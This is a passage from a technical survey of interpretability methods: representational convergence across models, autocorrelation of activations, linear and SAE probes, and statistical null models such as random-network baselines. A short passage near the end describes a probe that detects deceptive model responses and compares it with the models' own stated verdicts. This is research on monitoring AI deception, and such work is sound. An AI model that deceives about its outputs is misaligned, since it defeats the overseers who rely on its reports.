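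In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that CKA and nearest neighbours differ in two ways at once. CKA covers the whole dataset instead of small neighbourhoods, and it depends on exact values instead of only on which inputs are near each other. To separate these differences, they used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. For 1,024 inputs it has 1,023 links, some of which join distant groups. The share of links that two networks had in common generally rose with model size, even after calibration, which suggests that agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

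However, a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models, so comparing trees is again mostly a comparison of nearest neighbours. The other shared links were more common than expected by chance in at least 93% of model pairs, but they showed no established trend with size.

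You and colleagues have stronger evidence about distances. They gave each shared neighbour a weight that depends on how well the two networks agree on its distance:

weight = exp(−|log(distance in network 1 / distance in network 2)| / τ).

With τ at 0.1, a neighbour whose distances differ by 10% has a weight of 0.39, and with τ at 0.01 its weight is almost zero. The calibrated neighbour score fell to 39% of its original value with τ at 0.1 and to 6% with τ at 0.01. Some drop is inevitable because the weights can only lower the score, but the trend with model size also became flatter, which supports the finding that models agree more on neighbours than on distances.

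### How local is a neighbourhood?

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the shared neighbourhoods are local. In a collection of 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%. An image of a car may have other vehicles among its neighbours because the collection contains nothing more similar.

They therefore kept the original images and captions as queries and searched for neighbours in much larger collections. For OpenLLaMA and DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 images to 0.008 with 15 million. The lower score is still about 12,000 times the chance score. (Koepke and colleagues put it at about 800 times, which would fit a collection of one million.) But most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that they had failed to remove. Pairs of vision models and pairs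 of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so having more images does not alone explain the drop.

The score was stable when the number of neighbours was always 1% of the collection. However, 1% of a collection of 15 million images is 150,000 images, which is too many to be a local neighbourhood. Shi and colleagues point out that ten neighbours in a larger collection test finer distinctions, so at least part of the drop comes from a change of scale. This is compatible with the argument by Koepke and colleagues that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

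More detailed captions increased the agreement between vision and language models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, until the captions reached 100 to 250 words. At that length, the agreement was 83 to 92% of that between vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58% when measured by RSA. Koepke and colleagues attribute the difference to CKA's emphasis on a few large directions, which mostly reflect broad categories.

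### What each side can still maintain

Defenders of the Platonic hypothesis can point out that nobody has ruled out global convergence, and that the trend in CKA may survive when researchers choose the layers in advance. Huh and colleagues also expected captions that omit information to limit the agreement. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but reports no consensus on what the networks are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes a more modest view, that models converge on the statistical structure behind their data, which makes no claim about a single underlying reality.

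Among earlier language models, the more capable ones shared more neighbours with the vision model DINOv2. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that this trend no longer held for recent ones when they measured capability by scores on reasoning and knowledge tests. It partly continued when they used text prediction or common-sense questions instead.

Supporters of the Aristotelian hypothesis can argue that, after calibration, neighbour overlap is well above chance and rises with model size, as You and colleagues confirmed on the same kind of data. Their claim would still hold if global convergence turned out to be real. But they have shown it only for neighbourhoods of about 1% of the data, and the trend with model size disappeared when Koepke and colleagues looked for ten neighbours among a million images.

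The conclusions on both sides also depend on how researchers treat very large activations. Huh and colleagues capped values at the 95th percentile because transformers have extreme outliers. When Shi and colleagues did the same, CKA and neighbour overlap in the middle layers of BLOOMZ both rose with model size (rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.84 after subtracting the chance score). When they only scaled each vector to length 1, both measures fell with model size (−1.00 and −0.92). These figures are for one family of models at one depth, but they show that even the neighbour trend, which remains after calibration, can reverse when outliers are treated differently.

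## How activations change along a text

Reordering the rows of an activation matrix leaves its means, correlations and principal components unchanged, so methods based on them don't use the order of the tokens in a text. That order shows how long a piece of information stays in the activations, and it affects how much evidence a recording contains.

### Autocorrelation

The autocorrelation at lag τ measures how similar activations are to those τ tokens earlier in the same text. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, define it for whole activation vectors. They subtract the average vector at each position, scale the results so that their squared length averages 1, and compute

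c(τ) = average over texts of (vector at position T − τ) · (vector at position T).

At lag 0 this is 1, and for unrelated vectors it is 0.

Suppose one unit has the value 0.71 in passages about sport and −0.71 in passages about politics, while a second unit takes one of these values at random for every token. If the subject never changes within a text, the autocorrelation c(τ) is 0.5 at every lag τ above zero, and all of it comes from the first unit. If the subject has a 5% chance of switching at each token, the first unit's contribution is multiplied by 0.9 for each token of lag. The autocorrelation is then 0.5 × 0.9^τ, or 0.45 at lag 1 and 0.17 at lag 10. A slow decay therefore means that something in the activations persists over many tokens, but the curve does not show what it is.

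### A language with a known hierarchy

To find out what produces the decay, Cagnetta and Acevedo trained a five-block transformer on an artificial language whose hidden variables they knew. Each sentence starts as a single symbol. A rule replaces it with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with a pair, and after five rounds there are 32 tokens. A symbol one level above the tokens determines two of them and a symbol two levels above determines four, so more abstract symbols determine longer stretches of text.

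A network that reads from left to right can determine a hidden symbol with certainty only after it has read all the tokens under it. The symbol for tokens 17 to 24 becomes certain at token 24 and remains useful until the end of the sentence, because the last eight tokens depend on the same parent symbol. If the network keeps encoding this symbol in the same direction, the symbol adds to the correlation between token 31, the last one the network reads, and every token back to 24, which is at lag 7. Similarly, the symbol for tokens 25 to 28 contributes up to lag 3, and the symbol for tokens 29 and 30 only at lag 1. The autocorrelation should therefore fall in steps after lags 1, 3 and 7.

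The measured curve had these steps. In layer 4, it fell sevenfold between lags 3 and 4 and thirteenfold between lags 7 and 8. To predict its height, Cagnetta and Acevedo used regression to estimate how the network encodes each hidden symbol at each position, then calculated the autocorrelation these codes would produce. Symbols encoded at both positions accounted for roughly 55 to 95% of the measured curve in layers 3 and 4, up to lag 7. The regressions did not compare positions, so this agreement does not come from fitting the curve.

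The prediction failed in the fifth and last layer, where it was 2.6 times the measured value at lag 1. By that layer, most of the long-lasting codes had disappeared and the activations mainly represented upcoming tokens. The experiment also covered only one set of rules and one training run.

Before training, the autocorrelation was positive and almost the same at every lag. Attention in an untrained network spreads nearly evenly over the earlier tokens, so it mixes much of the same information into every position. A long tail can therefore appear without any hidden variables. The steps are much better evidence of hidden variables, because they emerged one after another during training, as the network learned successive levels of the hierarchy.

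### Persistence in real models

Cagnetta and Acevedo also studied five language models with 160 million to 9 billion parameters. At a given lag, deeper layers generally had higher autocorrelation. The hidden variables of ordinary text are unknown, so they used SAE features as substitutes. They defined a feature's persistence as the number of consecutive tokens on which it is active.

Persistence also grew with depth, mostly in the first half of each network, but the runs were short. In Gemma 2 2B, the average persistence of a layer's 1,000 most active features rose from 1.1 tokens to 1.8. Across layers, average persistence correlated with total autocorrelation at 0.59 to 0.92. This is weak evidence of a connection, since any two quantities that rise with depth will correlate.

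A more informative test in Gemma 2 2B put the tokens of each text in random order, which preserves how often every feature fires but breaks up the runs of consecutive tokens on which it fires. Average persistence then stayed between 1.1 and 1.3 tokens, so most of its growth depends on token order. Autocorrelation became flat, at a level that was higher in deeper layers. This level comes from each text's average activation, which may reflect the text's subject or style. When the researchers subtracted that average from the unshuffled activations, autocorrelation stopped growing about halfway through the networks. The very long autocorrelation tails in the deepest layers therefore come mainly from these text-wide averages.

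In long runs of persistent features, the researchers then removed a feature's direction from every token except the last and measured how far the correlation with the last token fell. Removing one persistent feature lowered it by 3 to 13%, while removing a feature that was active but not persistent lowered it by at most 0.7%. Removing all active features lowered it by 44 to 68%. The comparison between single features is somewhat uneven, because in Gemma 2 9B the persistent feature typically accounted for about four times as much of the activation's squared length as the non-persistent one. The researchers recalculated the correlation without running the rest of the network, so the test shows what the autocorrelation consists of but doesn't measure effects on the model's output.

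*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) supports the idea that features last. After a feature fires, the activations' component along its direction fades more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones. However, *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that features for concepts often fire at scattered positions rather than on neighbouring tokens, so it trains SAEs on the average activation of a whole span. The two findings are compatible because an SAE sets small amounts to zero, so a feature can stop firing while a weaker trace of it remains in the activations.

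### Statistics that depend on position

A sequence is stationary if its statistics are the same at every position. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that activations in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B are not stationary. Their autocorrelation at a given lag depends on the position in the text, and the number of dimensions they occupy rises steadily with position.

They call this number the intrinsic dimension, but it is closer to the effective dimension from principal component analysis than to estimates based on nearest neighbours. They compare activations at the same position in different texts and calculate

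dimension = 1 / average squared cosine similarity.

An average of 0.01 gives 100 dimensions. Shuffling the positions within each text kept the dimension nearly constant, so the formula alone does not explain the rise. The dimension may rise because later tokens have more context to represent. But the measure does not subtract the mean, so it would also rise if a component common to all texts became weaker at later positions.

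Lubana and colleagues also found that a weighted sum of the activations at the preceding 500 tokens of a text reproduced up to 80% of the variance in the current activation. The weights are chosen with the current activation already known, so the result is not a forecast. Even 500 random directions would reproduce about 22% of variance spread evenly over the 2,304 units of Gemma 2 2B. Activations from an unrelated text would probably reproduce more than that, because different texts share many of their main directions.

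These results conflict with the assumptions of ordinary SAEs. An SAE's training loss sums a separate term for each token. Lubana and colleagues show that this amounts to assuming that a token's features are independent of those before it, and that the number of active features follows the same distribution at every position. If later activations have more dimensions, the fixed number of features in a TopK SAE may be too small. In that case, an accurate SAE has to switch between different sets of features even for activations that are very close, which can break a smooth curve into pieces.

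Under the independence assumption, training does not encourage SAE features to persist along a text. They can still persist, because similar activations produce similar features.

### Separating what the context predicts

As an alternative, Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a predictable part and a novel part. An attention layer computes the predictable part from earlier tokens, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) encodes the remainder. The method treats only the novel part as independent from token to token.

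The method explained 79% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations on web text, the same as the best ordinary SAE. A Fourier transform was then used to separate slow changes in the activations from fast ones. The predictable part had a CKA similarity of 0.75 to the slow changes, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for ordinary SAEs. The SAEs were more similar to the fast changes, at 0.54.

Part of this difference comes from the method itself, because a weighted average over many earlier tokens will usually change slowly whatever the text. A test with a known answer is more convincing. The researchers arranged nine words in a three-by-three grid and gave the model a 500-token list produced by moving randomly between neighbouring words. The model could learn the grid only from this list. Principal components of the predictable part showed the grid clearly, while those of ordinary SAE features showed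 it only partially. Replacing one word's predictable part with another's changed the model's next-word predictions as expected for four of the nine words.

The method still has practical problems. Training often failed on Llama models until the researchers changed the type of SAE used for the novel part. In a layer about 80% of the way through Llama, the novel part accounted for most of the reconstruction. Lubana and colleagues suggest that deep layers may discard context that is no longer useful, which would be consistent with the loss of long-lasting codes in the last layer of the artificial-language model.

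### Token covariance maps

An ordinary covariance matrix compares units across tokens. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, reverses the roles and compares tokens across units. For a prompt with T tokens and D units, let H be the activation matrix of one layer after subtracting each unit's mean over the prompt. The token covariance map is

C = HHᵀ/D,

a table with T rows and T columns. Its nonzero eigenvalues are the same as those of the prompt's ordinary covariance matrix, up to a constant factor. The advantage is that its rows and columns are positions in the prompt, so one block of the table might show how the question relates to the second answer option.

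Eliasof computed these maps for 14 language models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, covering 19,880 model-prompt pairs. In 99.97% of them, the effective rank was lowest at a layer between the first and the last. In later layers, patterns appeared in the blocks that link the question to the options and the options to one another. Eliasof concludes that models first compress the prompt and then compare the options.

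Massive activations offer a simpler explanation for the compression. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that a single very long token vector is enough to cause it. If M is the squared length of the first token's vector and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, one direction must hold at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. For example, if the first vector has length 100 and 99 others have length 1, that share is at least 10,000/10,099, or about 99%. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented the massive activation in Llama 3 8B, the entropy of the spectrum stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02.

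Subtracting the mean, as Eliasof did, does not solve this problem. If the first of 100 vectors has length 1,000 and the other 99 have length 1, the mean has a length of about 10, and subtracting it leaves those 99 pointing in nearly the same direction. Eliasof also tried scaling every token to the same length after this step and still found an interior minimum in 91% of cases, but scaling would not remove the shared direction. Leaving out the first token would be a better test. The later rise in rank may have the same cause, since the last blocks of many models cancel their massive activations.

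The evidence that the model compares the options is mixed. In one control, Eliasof changed only the instruction, asking the model to inspect the text instead of choosing an answer. The compression occurred in almost exactly the same layers, and the later patterns showed no clear difference, so they do not depend on the instruction to choose. Replacing the options with placeholders weakened these patterns, so they at least reflect the content of the options.

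Eliasof also intervened near the most compressed layer. Copying in the activations of a different answer option there made that option the model's top choice in about 10% of cases. This shows that the activations at an option's position affect the choice, but not that the covariance pattern does. In another experiment, keeping only the strongest quarter of the covariance components lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points. Random noise of the same size disrupted the later patterns at least as much.

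### Effective sample size

Autocorrelation also reduces how much an analyst learns from each additional token. The mean of n independent values with variance σ² has a variance of σ²/n. If the correlation between values falls by a factor of 0.9 per token, as for the sport and politics unit, the variance of the mean is larger by a factor of about

1 + 2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 1 + 2 × 9 = 19.

A recording of 19,000 tokens therefore estimates the mean about as well as 1,000 independent tokens, so its effective sample size is about 1,000. The multiplier is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) for a decay factor ρ, which gives 3 at ρ = 0.5 and 199 at ρ = 0.99.

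The same problem affects correlations between neurons. For two unrelated neurons that both have a decay factor of 0.9, the multiplier is (1 + 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or about 9.5. Over 4,000 tokens, their chance correlation has a standard deviation of 0.049, compared with 0.016 for independent tokens. Shuffling one neuron's values to create a null model destroys their order, so it gives the smaller figure and makes chance correlations look significant. Pairing one neuron's values with the other's from a different text avoids this, because it preserves the order within each text.

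An offset shared by a whole text is an even bigger problem, because recording more of the text does not average it out. Suppose such offsets account for a fifth of a unit's variance and the rest is independent from token to token. The effective sample size of one text is then at most five tokens, however long the text is. A million tokens from 1,000 texts have an effective sample size of about 5,000, compared with about 48,000 for a million tokens from 10,000 shorter texts. Recording more texts is therefore usually better than recording longer ones. Cheng and colleagues largely avoided the problem in their study of intrinsic dimension by using only the last token of each passage.

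## Regression on known labels and tests against chance

With most of the methods so far, the analyst finds structure in the activations, such as a direction, and then has to interpret it. In supervised methods, the analyst first chooses a property, for example whether a film review is positive, then labels a set of inputs and measures how well the activations predict the labels. But activations can predict a label for reasons unrelated to what the network learned.

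### Class means and linear probes

The simplest method averages the activation vectors of the inputs labelled "yes", does the same for those labelled "no", and subtracts one average from the other. The dot product of this difference with a new activation vector gives a score. A linear probe also computes a weighted sum of the units, but its weights are fitted to predict the labels, usually by logistic regression.

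Suppose two units have these activations on eight reviews:

| Review | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | 5 × unit 1 − 4 × unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| Negative | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Negative | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Positive | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Positive | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Positive | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Positive | 7 | 4 | 19 |

The class means are (5, 3) and (3, 3), so their difference is (2, 0) and the score depends only on unit 1. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Unit 1 ranks 12 of the 16 pairs correctly and ties on one, so its AUROC is 12.5/16, or 0.78.

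Within each class, the two units tend to rise and fall together. Subtracting some of unit 2 from unit 1 cancels this shared variation. Fisher's discriminant finds the best amount from the covariance matrix Σ within the classes and the difference in means Δ:

w = Σ⁻¹Δ

Here both units have a variance of 2.5 within each class and their covariance is 2, so the weights are proportional to 5 and −4. The last column of the table ranks 15 of the 16 pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.94. Unit 2's weight is almost as large in magnitude as unit 1's, although unit 2 has the same average in both classes. A unit can therefore have a large probe weight even if its average does not vary with the property.

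In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared the two approaches in three language models, using true and false answers and positive and negative reviews. Σ has no inverse when there are fewer examples than units, so they added a constant to every variance. A very large constant gives back the difference in means, and a moderate one worked best. The adjusted directions had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on new examples, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference. However, the plain difference, or a direction closer to it, was better for changing the models' behaviour.

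The adjustment does not always help. In a medical question-answering test from *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), logistic probes averaged 0.721 and differences in means averaged 0.724. Probe weights can also be less stable than differences in means. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compares directions computed from separate halves of the data. For one model on English text, agreement was 0.86 for differences in means and 0.52 for probe weights, though the researchers did not choose the layer for the probe's stability.

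### Held-out data and a recent result

A linear probe on 4,096 units can nearly always fit 1,000 labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Its score on the examples used for fitting is therefore meaningless, and the analyst must test it on other examples. Related examples must all go in the same set, either for fitting or for testing. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), which uses probes to detect the intent behind a message, always tests on phrasings that were not used for fitting. In a deliberately flawed version, the researchers let distinctive wording give away the label and held out no phrasings. The probe then scored 1.00 at every layer.

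In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's activations before it writes anything predict whether it will answer a question correctly. They studied six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each question. They then marked each model's answers right or wrong and used the difference between the mean activations for the two groups as the direction. They set aside 10,000 trivia questions only for choosing the layer, so that they would not test the direction on the same data.

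They compared the direction with two alternatives. One was a classifier that saw only a general-purpose embedding of the question, produced by a separate model. The other was the confidence that the model stated when asked. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the six models, with the direction and the classifier both trained only on trivia questions:

| Test questions | Direction | Question embedding | Stated confidence |
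|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On trivia, the embedding classifier beat the direction for five of the six models, so much of the direction's score may come from how hard the questions are in general. The classifier did much worse on other subjects, so those results are better evidence that the activations contain something about the model's own knowledge. As few as 160 training questions gave a robust direction. When models replied "I don't know", their activations were usually at the low end of the direction.

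However, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence predicted whether its arithmetic was correct better than the direction did (0.91 to 0.84). No method worked well on word problems. Directions trained on the smaller datasets were mostly perpendicular to one another, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that some of these directions capture cues specific to a dataset rather than correctness.

### Probes on sparse features

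If SAE features are closer to the network's own concepts than raw units are, they should make better inputs for a probe. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this, mostly with Gemma-2-9B, on 113 yes-or-no tasks such as recognising front-page headlines. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes. They were compared with methods that used the raw activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

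The researchers chose a method for each task using validation data, because picking the best of many SAEs by test score would have favoured the SAEs. They then compared test scores with and without SAE probes among the options. When SAE probes were available, the procedure chose one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also did not help on average when there were few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

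They also often did worse when the test inputs changed. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it responded to the English words.

How often SAE probes beat the baselines depends heavily on which baselines are used. When the SAE probes and the baselines both read only the last token, the SAE probes did better on 2.2% of tasks. The figure rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use the highest value of each feature over the whole text while the baselines still read only the last token. It fell to 8.7% once the researchers added a baseline that could also use every token. Kantamneni and colleagues do not judge SAEs in general by these results, since even a perfect list of features might give a probe only a small advantage.

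### Fitting a symbolic structure

A probe predicts one label at a time from a network's activations. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) reverses the regression and predicts the activations from a full symbolic description of the input. Its method, DISCOVER, describes an input as a set of "fillers", such as words, each paired with a "role", such as subject or object.

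Roles are necessary because adding up word vectors loses their order. Suppose "cats" is (1, 0) and "dogs" is (0, 1). Their sum is (1, 1) whichever animal chases the other. Now let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1), and multiply every entry of a filler by every entry of its role. Each pair becomes a two-by-two table, and the tables for one sentence add up to

| | Subject | Object |
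|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Dogs | 0 | 1 |

for "cats chase dogs" (leaving out the verb). For "dogs chase cats", the ones and zeros trade places. DISCOVER converts the summed table into a predicted activation vector:

activations ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here f is a filler vector, r is a role vector and ⊗ is the multiplication just described. Training fits all the vectors, the matrix W and the constant b by minimising the squared error. The researchers have to specify the roles.

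They then replace the network's real activations with the predicted ones and check whether it still gives the right answer. In the largest test, they replaced the activations of the input in all 25 recorded layers of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The six tasks covered arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. With roles designed for each task, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

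The null model gives every word the same role, so it preserves which words are present but not their arrangement. It did poorly in small networks trained to copy, reverse or interleave letters, and well in networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant. Having more parameters does not explain why some schemes did better, because in the networks that handled letter order, a scheme with 729 roles did worse than one with 21.

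McCoy and colleagues also edited single pairs. In one edit, they subtracted the vector for "polite" describing the object and added the one for "polite" describing the subject. GPT-OSS then continued as if the sentence had been about polite economists instead of polite tourists. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the expected answer 90% of the time on average.

A flexible enough fit could memorise a vector for each combination of word and role. To rule this out, the researchers withheld some combinations from training. Without a systematic code, the best strategy for n unfamiliar pairs is to put the leftover words into the empty positions at random, which succeeds with probability 1/n!, or 1/6 for three pairs. DISCOVER did much better than chance in nearly all the small networks, and also when predicting language models' activations at the full stop after a sentence.

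This is strong evidence that the activations contain something close to the proposed structure, although the full replacement test covers only one language model and short, formulaic inputs. The evidence does not establish that the structure is the simplest one that fits. A separate network trained to reconstruct complex sentences from the activations at the full stop often did much better when given DISCOVER's approximations of those activations. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the language models implement the structure imperfectly.

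### What a high score can reflect

A probe can predict a label by using something that only correlates with it. In one task from Kantamneni and colleagues, an SAE feature distinguished ChatGPT text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82. The feature fired mainly on punctuation, and it separated the two classes because the ChatGPT samples more often ended in a full stop. Testing on held-out data cannot reveal this problem if that data contains the same correlation.

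In the extreme case, two labels are identical throughout the training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes trained only on cases where the model's instructions prescribe the true answer. "True" and "prescribed" are then the same label, so scores on similar cases can't show which one the probe detects. When the instructions prescribed a false answer, these probes scored near zero at the final layer, which means they ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. Probes trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000. The activations therefore contained the truth even when the instructions prescribed a false answer, but the first training set provided no way to distinguish the true answer from the prescribed one.

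A useful check on a probe is to predict the same label without activations. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) uses probes to predict which of two conflicting instructions a model will follow. The best probe was 97% accurate, but a classifier given only the types of the two instructions reached 80%. The activations therefore added 17 percentage points, although the probe beat random guessing by 47.

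### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal correlated with the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for how many would pass by chance.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that research on neural networks has the same weakness. As an example, they ran a BERT with random weights on 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over the tokens of each sentence. Several principal components correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted the label better than chance on held-out sentences.

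Luck can explain some of the correlations. A test at the 5% level gives a false hit 5% of the time when there is nothing to find. An analyst who tests 50 components in each of BERT's 12 layers makes 600 tests, and if they are independent,

600 × 0.05 = 30

will be false hits on average. With 300 sentences, any correlation above about 0.11 would count.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 600 tests each p-value must be below 0.05/600, or about 0.00008. The smallest significant correlation doubles to about 0.22. The correction keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, but it can miss many weak but real effects.

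The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows some false hits but limits their expected share. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with a limit of k × 0.05/600. It then finds the last p-value at or below its limit and counts that one and all those ranked before it as hits. At rank 24 the limit is 0.002. If the 24th p-value is 0.0018 and every later one is above its limit, the analyst reports 24 hits and can expect at most about one to be false. The guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of dependence, while Bonferroni works under any kind.

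The probe's success is probably not due to chance, so neither correction would remove it. As with SAEs on random networks, different words still have different vectors. The average vector for a sentence therefore depends on its words, and words such as "awful" and "wonderful" predict the label. Using more sentences would only make the result more statistically significant.

### Four kinds of failure

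The revised version of the paper sorts such problems into four kinds. Estimation error comes from limited data, as when two halves of a dataset give different directions. Misspecification means that no explanation of the permitted type fits well, as would happen if an analyst described the circle of weekdays with a single straight direction. In other cases the estimate is accurate but measures something other than what is claimed. For example, probe accuracy measures whether information is present, but researchers may report it as evidence that the network uses the information.

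The remaining kind, which Méloux and colleagues consider the cause of most of the trouble, is non-identifiability, which means that incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. Collecting more of the same evidence therefore doesn't help researchers choose between them. They give the example of a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher fixes B at 0, the network still works, which suggests that A alone produces the output, but fixing A at 0 suggests the same about B. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help, because the two are equally simple. A different experiment can rule out both. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, which the explanation based on B alone fails to predict. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation based on A alone in the same way, so only the explanation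 with both units remains.

### A test against random networks

For the salmon problem itself, Méloux and colleagues propose repeating the whole analysis on many random versions of the network. If B is the number of random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or 0.04.

They applied the test to three probing tasks with 100 random networks each. For sentiment, now with 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. The advantage over the random networks grew in later layers, so it might be significant in a larger sample. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. The researchers point out that the other layers still contain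 that information, but much of it is already available from the word vectors.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. This time the random networks kept the trained word vectors, and only the blocks were randomised. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Passing them through random blocks lowered this to about 38%, while the trained blocks raised it slightly. By the last layers, the trained network predicted location clearly better than the random ones. The trained network does learn something about geography beyond its word vectors, but comparing it only with guessing would have greatly overstated how much the blocks contribute.

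The test needs many random networks when there are many hypotheses. With 100 random networks, p cannot be lower than 1/101, so no result could pass a Bonferroni correction for 600 tests at the 0.05 level, which requires at least 11,999 random networks. Researchers can use fewer if they record only the highest of the 600 scores in each random network and compare the trained network's scores with those. Calibration by shuffling does the same for the best-matching pair of layers.

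### Which null model to use

A random network is only one possible null model, and each kind answers a different question:

| Null model | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Could luck or overfitting produce this score? |
| Control task, such as a random but fixed label for each word | Could the probe succeed by memorising words? |
| Classifier on the words or other facts about the input | Do the activations add anything to what is obvious from the input? |
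| Random directions or rotated activations | Is this particular direction or unit special? |
| Random weights throughout | Does the result depend on training at all? |
| Random blocks with trained word vectors | Do the blocks add anything to the word vectors? |
| Early checkpoints | At what point in training did the result appear? |

Shuffled labels are the most common baseline and the easiest to beat. The random BERT would beat them, because its activations do predict sentiment. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) shows how much the choice of baseline can matter for a single probe. The probe predicts whether a response is deceptive from activations recorded just before the model gives its own verdict, and it scores 0.92 to 0.96. The 95th percentile was 0.53 to 0.54 with shuffled labels, but 0.75 to 0.87 with random directions. The models' stated verdicts scored 0.88 and 0.92. The probe beats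 all of these, but its lead over the stated verdicts is small.

A control task is harder to beat than shuffled labels because a probe can learn it. If each word type has a fixed random label, a probe with enough capacity can memorise the labels and get them right whenever the same words recur. A probe that does almost as well on this task as on parts of speech may be doing little more than recognising words. Early checkpoints are the least clear-cut null, since a partly trained network may already have learned the property. They are more useful for finding when a result emerges during training than for rejecting it.

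### Objections to the statistical approach

Méloux and colleagues discuss several alternatives to their position, including the view that interpretability needs better methods rather than more statistics. They reply that many improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's capacity, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one method at a time. DISCOVER supports both views, since its most convincing evidence comes from a richer model of the activations and a strict test on withheld combinations.

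Others hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, and that the task is to find it. This is compatible with the statistical view, because anyone looking for the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. Simplicity can help choose between explanations, as elsewhere in science, but not in cases like that of units A and B. Another proposal is to treat explanations purely as descriptive statistics, without any causal claims. Méloux and colleagues accept this for questions about what activations contain, but not for claims that a component carries out a step of the computation.

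The most serious alternative is to judge explanations by whether they are useful. A company that wants to flag wrong answers needs to know whether the direction it uses works on new questions and beats simpler predictors, such as the question embeddings in *No Answer Needed*. A comparison with random networks would be of little use to the company, because it does not need to know whether training produced the direction. Méloux and colleagues agree with much of this but insist that a test of usefulness also needs a baseline and an estimate of uncertainty.

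They exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. This is reasonable, since testing every plot against 100 random networks would discourage exploration. But the analyst should test any pattern found this way on inputs that were not used to find it.

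## Whether a regularity in activations is one the network uses

A pattern in activations can differ from what every null model predicts and still have no effect on the network's output. Comparisons with random networks rule out patterns that do not depend on training, but a trained network can also contain patterns that its later layers do not use. Researchers can test how well the usual methods identify a mechanism by applying them to a system they already understand.

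### A microprocessor with a known design

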